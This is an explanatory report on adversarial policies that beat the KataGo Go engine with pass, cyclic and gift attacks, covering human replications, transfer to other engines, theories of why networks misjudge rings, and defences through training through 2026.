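| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages the policy over rotations and reflections, as KataGo does | Up to eight runs |
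| A-MCTS-R | Runs the victim's full search | One run per victim visit |
| A-MCTS-VM (proposed) | Draws a move from a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the victim's moves | One run, plus extra training and access to the weights |

The main attacks used A-MCTS-S with 600 visits per move. Apart from the averaging, A-MCTS-S perfectly predicts a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does. A-MCTS-R corrects this but requires far more computation. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, making 600 predictions for a single move would take about 2.5 million runs of the victim's network.

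A network with random weights almost always loses to KataGo, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's training method helps a little because the network also learns to predict which side will own each point, which it can do even from lost games. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against a weak one and moved it to a stronger one when it won often enough.

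For the first attack, this curriculum had six networks, all playing without search, and the adversary advanced once it won more than half its games. The curriculum for the second attack had 28 stages. The adversary faced ten older networks and then the strongest one, all without search. The strongest network then played with 2 visits per move, and this number doubled at each stage until it reached 131,072. From the 2-visit stage onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

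### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes the strategy. The adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters some weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, ending the game.

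The version of the Tromp-Taylor rules used in the experiment leaves the weak stones on the board, so KataGo gets no points for the empty area they touch. Suppose KataGo has 60 stones and one large area containing 215 empty points and 6 enemy stones, while the adversary has 80 points in its corner. Two human players would agree that the 6 stones are dead and score the game 281–80 for KataGo. Under the computer rules, KataGo gets points only for its 60 stones and the adversary wins with 86, even if KataGo is White and receives the 6.5-point bonus.

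These rules remove dead stones only inside territory whose borders the opponent could never capture, even if the owner passed on every turn. KataGo ended the game before its territory was that secure.

In the forum thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter objected that KataGo plays by human rules and would have won under them, but later called the situation less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, and that its training used these rules at least as often as any others. They had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass more like a human.

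That makes the pass a real mistake, but perhaps KataGo had little practice avoiding it. David Wu estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% including close variants. The attack would also fail against a human-style opponent who insisted on removing dead stones.

KataGo's forecasts were badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning in every game and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a neural network can judge these positions.

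Even a cruder opponent could exploit KataGo's tendency to pass early. It made random legal moves, passed when that would win, and won every game against an older KataGo network that played without search.

A little search was enough to stop the pass attack. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, the adversary won 100% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. Switching to A-MCTS-R raised the win rate against 8 visits to 88%, but the adversary won only 8% of games when KataGo had 16 visits. This is expected, because search lets KataGo consider the adversary's pass after its own and find the final score.

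### A rule against passing early

Wang and colleagues then changed the victim's code so that it couldn't pass while it had a legal move outside its fully secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 2,048 visits, the modified version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, a loss of about 27 Elo.

The rule also created a new weakness. In a situation called *seki*, neither player should move in part of the board, because whoever moves first loses stones there. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, but the modified version has to play and loses by 25.5. A separate adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions consistently. It beat the modified KataGo but lost to the original.

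A new attack on the modified version might therefore exploit only the new rule, so the researchers also tested their next adversary against the original KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the modified KataGo, the new adversary learned a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. The table shows its results with 600 visits per move:

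| Victim | Visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Modified KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The attack works about equally well on both versions, so it doesn't depend on the passing rule. If the adversary played both colours equally often, a win rate of 97.3% means an exploitability of at least about 0.95 out of 1. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used much larger searches, and human players have since learned to win the same way.

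At 4,096 visits, KataGo should be far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating at 4,500 with only 512 visits, more than 600 points above the top-ranked player at the time. They calculated this by chaining results between engines, which assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones. That assumption fails for the adversary but is still reasonable for engines that play ordinary Go.

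Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final version needed about a million training games, or about 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Its share of the computation was much larger than its share of the games because the last stages of training used victims with large searches, so each game required more computation.

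A Go expert on the team looked at the adversary's games from throughout training and found no clear plan at first, only captures that early KataGo networks failed to prevent. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and lose the whole group on the next move.

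This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits, where the search could find such an immediate capture. The adversary had mostly switched to rings by 270 million steps, but it didn't win consistently against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. By then, it was setting traps in which KataGo's decisive mistake came several moves before the capture. Successful attacks seemed to need a gap of at least three moves.

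More search didn't improve the adversary's play. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits. It also needed room to build a ring, and won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### One game, from bait to capture

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary plays White against the modified KataGo with 1,600 visits. White plays poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%. A strong human player would also prefer Black.

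At move 20, White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by ordinary standards, but it serves as bait. White plays most of its other stones close to the edges, leaving the centre to Black. The researchers suspect this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often leaves White's moves there unanswered.

Black's stones surround the bait and eventually form a ring. At move 74, White begins to build a second ring around Black's, and spends more than 100 moves on it. Black's ring now has white stones inside and outside. To survive, it must capture some of them, connect to another black group, or make two eyes.

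Until move 189, Black could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might find such a move, but KataGo doesn't, and after move 189 the ring is lost. Black can't recover in the remaining 109 moves.

In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. In one randomly chosen game, it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

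The strategy gives up so much of the board that the adversary loses heavily when the attack fails. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the project's website, shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

The team's expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of completing it. In six, KataGo broke out, often with moves it might have played anyway. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape. Some of these failures occurred because A-MCTS predicted the victim's moves as if it played without search. The adversary delayed the capture because A-MCTS predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, but KataGo defended it.

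### Beating KataGo and losing to a novice

Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors, who was a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. According to *Human games*, he also beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. Results that form a circle like this are called non-transitive. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern to distinguish an attack from stronger play, since a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat novices.

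The games against humans were slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted the humans' moves as if KataGo were playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the pass adversary won only about 22% of its games against an older KataGo network that it had easily beaten earlier.

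No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 97.3% score puts the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo, which is itself far above a novice, so the adversary should almost never lose to a novice. A rating based on the adversary's KGS games would instead predict that it almost never beats KataGo.

Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. The adversary is evidence against this at KataGo's level, though the argument could still hold for players closer to perfection.

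The result also counts against the hope that enough self-play will remove every serious weakness. This KataGo network was trained on 56.6 million games and still had a weakness that the adversary learned to exploit in about a million games. In self-play, a player has little reason to try to surround a ring that its network scores as safe. Building the bait also means giving up most of the board, which loses the game unless the rest of the plan works. The adversary avoided this problem by training first against weak KataGo networks, which it could beat with simpler captures.

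More training doesn't necessarily make an engine harder to attack in every way. As the adversary got better at beating the strongest network playing without search, it began to lose more often to a very early one. The early network made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones, though it didn't seem to understand the traps any better.

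## Human players and other engines: how far the attack carries

The cyclic adversary trained for about a million games against KataGo and could query KataGo's network while choosing its moves. No ordinary opponent has these advantages, so the adversary's wins don't show whether anyone else could exploit the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's game records, learned the strategy and played it without computer help.

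Pelrine is a strong amateur. A post explaining the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, puts him at about 6 dan, roughly equal to an international master in chess and clearly below a professional.

### Pelrine's games

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot | Even games on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won at each handicap |
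| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |

JBXKata005, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, ran a custom version of KataGo, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. In the one game it won, Pelrine still captured a ring of its stones, but according to *Human games* the bot had enough points elsewhere.

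The handicap games are the most striking because the bot started with nine extra stones and lost. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent.

For the game at 100,000 visits, KataGo used a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. This network should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. The results at 100,000 visits are individual wins, so they show that the attack can work at that level of search but not how often it does.

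### The three stages

Wang and colleagues divide the human version of the attack into three stages:

1. Set up a small group inside the engine's area, and get the engine to surround it with a ring of stones.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine notices the danger and defends.

Throughout the game, the player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Pelrine lost one game on KGS because he held too little.

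In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring, so completing it was not a mistake in itself. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

The second stage can involve risks that would be foolish against a human. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine kept the ring surrounded instead of playing a safe connecting move. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had so many defects that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither.

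*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly advises the player, in the last stage, to start filling the ring's liberties even if counting them suggests that the engine will win the race to capture. The engine often plays elsewhere instead of fighting for its stones.

### Publicity and other players

Pelrine first beat KataGo in 2022, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). A Financial Times report made the results widely known in February 2023. Pelrine told the newspaper that the bot did not notice the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete, and that a human would easily have seen it (Vice, *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*). He had no computer help during the games (Engadget, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*).

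The coverage left some Go players unsure which program had lost. The forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) opened on 18 February with the question of whether it was KataGo. The 14 wins were against a bot running a modified KataGo, though Pelrine also beat the standard program.

Other people soon repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong engine from Tencent. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang adds that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten versions of KataGo that started with nine extra stones.

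The evidence for Golaxy, another strong Chinese engine, is weaker. The same user posted a video in which KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy all misjudged positions with rings. Wang pointed out that misjudging a prepared position doesn't prove that an opponent could reach one like it from an empty board. A later paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), lists Golaxy among the engines the attack works against, but nobody seems to have published a full game.

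### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary against two engines it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF up to 80,000. At these settings, each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level of play the researchers already considered superhuman. Because the adversary won so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% against ELF.

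Gleave and colleagues think even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these engines. ELF's 20–0 record against professionals is too short to confirm this expert estimate, because a player with a 10% chance of winning each game would still lose 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

Even so, 3.5% is a high win rate for an adversary that plays at a novice level, since an ordinary novice would have practically no chance against Leela Zero or ELF. Tony Wang calculated that someone who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, among the top 250 in the world. Wang also reports that the adversary beat both engines with the cyclic attack, so its wins were not lucky.

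### Why the adversary's win rate fell

When the adversary played Leela Zero or ELF, its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so its plans depended on moves that the real opponent often didn't play. The researchers kept this setup because modelling the other engines would have taken a lot of extra programming, and Tony Wang was not sure a better model would have helped much.

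Training against a single opponent probably also made the attack less effective against other engines. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player explains that the engines make the same huge misjudgements but differ in which of several nearly equal moves they choose. The adversary seems to have memorised KataGo's choices. Another engine may disrupt the attack by choosing a different move, even if it fails to detect the threat to its ring.

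According to the same commenter, the adversary often reaches a winning position and then makes several mistakes that would let the opponent escape. KataGo doesn't exploit these mistakes, so the adversary never learns to avoid them. Human attackers are usually worse at setting up the ring, but once they are winning, they close off the escape routes.

Pelrine's results fit this explanation. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, a much higher rate than the adversary's 6.1%. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero had less search in Pelrine's games than in the adversary's. But together with his win at 100,000 visits, these games suggest that the adversary's low win rate is due more to its narrow training than to Leela Zero's resistance to the attack.

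### A shared flaw or a shared design

David Wu tested three reimplementations of AlphaZero (Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo) on particular positions, and all three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo did. Several groups built these engines, which might suggest that the mistake arose independently in each.

But the engines have a lot in common. The open-source ones all use AlphaZero's combination of self-play, tree search and a convolutional network, the usual kind for Go. FineArt and Golaxy are closed, but Tseng and colleagues think they probably use the same design. Leela Zero also used ELF's data, and Leela Zero's creator, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, co-wrote the paper that introduced Sai.

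It therefore seems better to treat these engines as repeated trials of one method than as independent discoveries. The repetition still rules out a programming error in KataGo or an accident of one training run. To find which part of the method causes the mistake, researchers need an engine that lacks one of the shared parts, such as the one Tseng and colleagues built with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. The original adversary beat this engine in 2.5% of games without further training.

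Gleave and colleagues also cite the DeepMind attack on AlphaZero by Timbers and others. Two teams found two distinct exploits in two programs, which they argue is strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. A commenter in the online discussion questioned whether the exploits were really distinct. An early version of DeepMind's paper described an error in how AlphaZero evaluated passing near the end of the game, which sounds like the pass attack on KataGo. One of the researchers replied that the example board in that paper didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. Both could be right, since DeepMind's exploit may have differed from the cyclic attack but resembled the pass attack.

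The reason for the overlap hardly matters to an attacker. Someone without access to a closed engine such as FineArt can learn the strategy from games against an open engine and then try it on the closed one, and people have won this way.

### Whether the engines were superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further, arguing that the best engines are not superhuman if strong human players can beat them. The post first described Go as "unsolved", but the author changed the title after readers objected that a solved game is one for which perfect play is known.

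One commenter found it misleading to credit humans with the wins, because a program had found the strategy using 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where a player who wins with an opening idea from a computer, a friend or a book has still beaten him.

The commenter replied that testing millions of moves on a perfect simulation of Carlsen would be a borderline case. The author answered that nobody can memorise that many lines, so a person has to learn a general idea and apply it in new positions, as they would with a trainer's advice. Pelrine's games support this, since he used the same plan against different engines and handicaps.

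Strength and exploitability are different measures, so a fair human win doesn't settle whether an engine should be called "superhuman." Gleave and colleagues point out that a system can usually play better than top professionals and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations.

Elo ratings misstate Pelrine's strength, as they do the adversary's. His 14 wins in 15 games would put him about 460 points above the KGS bot, and therefore far above the professionals who normally lose to engines like it. The post is right if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the engine. But the word more commonly means that the engine beats the best humans in normal play, and in that sense KataGo was superhuman both before and after Pelrine's games.

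### Human wins against later engines

KataGo's developers began training it on positions with rings in December 2022. After studying the games of newer adversaries, Pelrine could still beat a network from December 2023, though one version of the attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. In the game he won, the last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may be why the engine missed the danger. A version with a larger ring was easier and worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

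Pelrine also tried an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. He succeeded when KataGo had one visit per move but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. His easiest win was against the transformer engine, which he beat with a ring at 65,536 visits.

The professional Ryan Li beat the transformer engine in a different way, by playing the Flying Dagger opening, which its training had not specifically covered. The engine won a second game in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

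Nobody seems to have published a game in which a human used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that the newer networks are safe, because the attack is no longer news and few people may be trying it.

Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 don't appear to be examples of the attack. Shin won the second game of the match by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). These margins look ordinary for Go, whereas the adversary's sample wins were all by at least 47.5 points.

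PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is accurate only if "series" means a formal match, since Pelrine had already won 14 games on KGS. Shin, the grandmaster in the article, also started with two extra stones, while Pelrine beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones.

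## Why cyclic groups mislead Go networks, and attempts to repair it

Go networks judge most groups of stones well but often overrate groups that form a ring. People judge a ring much as they judge any other group, by looking for eyes and counting liberties. David Wu has a theory about the cause of the networks' error, and he and others have tried several repairs since December 2022.

### Counting the same liberties again

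In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests that the error comes from the way a convolutional network passes a liberty count from stone to stone, one step per layer.

The simplest way to count a group's liberties under this restriction is for each stone to add its own liberties to the total it receives from the previous stone, and pass the sum on. Let a_i be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and m_i(t) the total that has reached it from one direction after *t* layers. Then

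m_i(t) = a_i + m_{i−1}(t − 1)

The liberty count for a line of stones stops growing once information from the far end has arrived. A ring has no far end, so the same liberties are counted again as information travels around it.

In an invented example, sixteen black stones have three liberties in all, each next to a different stone. The table compares the total at the last stone of an open line with that at any stone of a closed ring.

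| Layers | Open line | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 6 |
| 48 | 3 | 9 |

If the white group around the ring has five liberties, Black is losing the race to capture, but after two laps of counting, Black seems to be winning. The 40-block network in the original attack has about 80 convolutional layers, enough for five laps, though it is unlikely to use all of them for counting.

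To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already included. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they forget to record which points their code has visited, so the code works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Large rings that aren't safe for some other reason probably occur in less than 0.1% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

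Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. In many positions where KataGo misjudged a ring, breaking the ring removed the error, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside made no difference. This is good evidence that the closed loop triggers the error, but weaker evidence that KataGo miscounts liberties, because any method that relies on groups having ends would fail in the same positions.

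Two features of KataGo complicate the theory. Its input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network only has to calculate higher liberty counts and the liberties a group will have later in a fight. The network also has components that combine information from the whole board in a single layer, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. These probably help more with judging who is ahead than with working out which liberties belong to which group.

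Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but called the counting method a hypothesis that had not been explicitly confirmed. In the interview, Wu says that people are not entirely sure of the cause and gives another example of a rule that fails on loops. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't help the group survive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that forms a loop can live with two such eyes, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon. Applying this rule would underrate a ring, but KataGo overrates the rings in the attack, so the rule can't explain those losses by itself.

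Posting on a Go forum as lightvector, Wu recalled that other engines had misjudged loops a few years earlier, in positions with two-headed dragons. The adversary was the first program trained to aim for such positions.

### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Each layer has many channels, and each channel holds one number per point on the board. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one and was missing from the ring in the other.

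The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network trained on such positions and compared its activations with the original network's. The same channels stood out, and training on rings had changed them in much the same way as removing the stone had.

The comparison shows researchers where to look, but it doesn't show that these channels cause the error. The mistake may happen elsewhere, and the channels may only carry its result, such as an assessment that the ring is safe. Researchers could test for a cause by copying the channels' values from the broken ring into the network while it evaluates the closed one, and checking whether the evaluation becomes correct. The comparison also doesn't test a more specific prediction of Wu's theory, that some channel should hold a liberty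 count that grows with each lap.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's main training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wu wrote these positions by hand, based on the adversary's games. Go players online then found other kinds of cyclic group, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

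The network first learned to judge positions that occur shortly before the capture. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu explained that it would take several more networks for this knowledge to "propagate backward" to earlier positions. An attacker who made the capture unavoidable many moves in advance could probably still win.

The original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) when the network played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, for about 1,155 V100 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

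The extra training gained fewer wins per unit of computation than the original attack had. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that training KataGo much more on rings might eventually make it too computationally demanding to exploit.

### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

Tseng and colleagues tested this with two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Each had more than twice as much training on rings as the May 2023 network.

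A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. Training it and the earlier adversaries it was built on took 13% as much computation as training KataGo. The original attack took 10% by the same measure.

A second adversary started from an early version of the first that had not yet learned to use rings. It found the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits and took 6% as much computation to find as training the network.

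In this attack, KataGo adds a stone next to one that the adversary can capture, and so gives away two stones instead of one. The adversary captures both with a single stone, which KataGo would normally capture in return. But that would restore the board to its position before KataGo added its stone, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra move to revive a dead group.

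The project's page *Gift attack* describes a game in which play looks ordinary for more than 100 moves and KataGo takes an early lead. The gift is a strange mistake, because it wouldn't help KataGo even if repetition were legal. The network's input also marks the moves that the rule against repetition forbids. But that rule almost never affects the result, and similar shapes are harmless in most games, so the network may have learned to ignore the rule. The adversary needs only a mistake of two or three moves, which may be why extra search defeats this attack more easily than the cyclic one.

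In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, using 9% as much computation as KataGo's training had taken. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Seventeen months of training on rings had stopped the known attacks but not this one, which used a larger, more elongated ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

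Tseng and colleagues also tried training KataGo and its adversary in turn, starting with an undefended KataGo network from June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo on games played 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo until the adversary won most of its games or used up its computing budget.

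After each round of defence, KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely in all of them. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But after the ninth round, the newest adversary beat KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. That adversary had used 26% as much computation as KataGo and all the previous rounds together.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from the early version that did not use rings, but learned to use them. With 5% as much computation as the defended engine, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits, but also failed against larger searches. The defence therefore protected KataGo against attackers with no experience of the earlier rounds, provided it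 searched enough.

The defense also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the defended one, a difference of about 115 Elo. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss, because they used far more games against adversaries than Wu did.

The table shows the main attacks on defended engines. The last column gives the adversary's training computation as a share of the engine's.

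| Engine | Attack | Engine's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
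| After nine rounds | Cyclic, retrained original | 512 | 91% | 9% |

### New variants that people find just as easy

The successful cyclic attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can capture the inside group before losing the ring because that group has few liberties. Against the gift attack, the defender only has to keep the stones.

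Tseng and colleagues use this comparison to define one kind of robustness. An engine isn't "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and consistently do much better than the engine would. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses that point, but doesn't tell the person what is about to happen. All the defended engines failed this standard, since an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time.

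This test is demanding because the observer picks the moment. An amateur who played the whole game against a strong opponent would lose for other reasons. But the test illustrates the limits of the repairs, which taught KataGo to defend against particular rings but not the simple idea that protects a person against all of them.

The experiments also showed that defending against a fixed attack takes relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster way to generate different attacks might let an engine train on enough of them to cover the remaining gaps. It is unclear from nine rounds whether dozens of gaps remain or millions.

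### A transformer engine

If Wu's theory about convolution is right, a transformer might avoid the error. In a transformer, each point can take information from any other point in a single layer, so a liberty count doesn't have to travel around the ring.

Tseng and colleagues built such an engine and trained it from scratch on its own games. *Vision transformer*, a page of the project's website, rates the engine just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The engine also won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary beat it only occasionally, but after further training the adversary won 78% of games, even when the engine used 65,536 visits.

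The adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of the engine's 563. Most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the additional training took only about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the engine's total.

This result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, but convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo, because two kinds of network can make the same mistake for different reasons. The transformer had trained for less than 3% as long as the KataGo network in the original attack. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

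### Architecture, self-play or missing examples

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one, since games between copies of the same network are unlikely to test a judgement that both copies share. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but didn't try it.

A 2025 experiment complicates both explanations. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

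Architecture therefore seems to matter, even if changing it doesn't remove the weakness. Part of the improvement may come from the mixed network's general strength, since it also did better against ordinary opponents. The adversary had no chance to adapt to either network, and every defence Tseng and colleagues tried looked much better before the adversary adapted.

The convolutional network's results also suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness, because the network had learned only from human games and still lost most of the time. However, it was much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some games for other reasons.

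Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. According to Wu, an important ring comes up in top professional play only every few years, and usually makes news. The effect of adding examples also supports this explanation. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions had changed dramatically, although well under 1% of its games started from the added positions.

More examples alone were not enough. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played almost a fifth of its training games against an opponent that specialised in rings, and it still misjudged new ones. A commenter on Wu's theory had predicted that a network that can't recognise rings in general would keep learning to avoid them in one corner, losing in another, and forgetting the first lesson. As predicted, KataGo kept losing to new variants, but it did not forget the old ones, because its training data still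 included games from earlier rounds.

The most plausible explanation is that rings were too rare in ordinary games for the network to learn a correct rule, and when they became common in training, it learned many separate cases instead. Architecture may affect how many cases it needs. No experiment has yet taken networks that differ only in architecture, trained them by self-play with the same ring positions, and then attacked them with newly trained adversaries.

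### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. The result of a race to capture depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, how large the eyes are and whether three or four groups are involved. All of these can vary in positions with a ring too, so there will always be combinations that the network has not seen. Wu says people can usually pick up the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need far more.

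The notes for KataGo's releases from April 2025 to May 2026 don't list a specific repair for cyclic groups. One experimental feature could help people who review games with KataGo. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo's search finds a move it had missed, the engine can store the result and use it when the user goes back to an earlier position. The feature was off by default when released in October 2025, and it only helps once someone has found the right line.

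The larger change is the switch to transformers. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) introduced experimental code for training them in May. Version 1.17.0, the first release that could use them to play, followed on 29 July, according to KataGo's training page. The main training run received its first transformers on 25 August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September, the project reported that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks.

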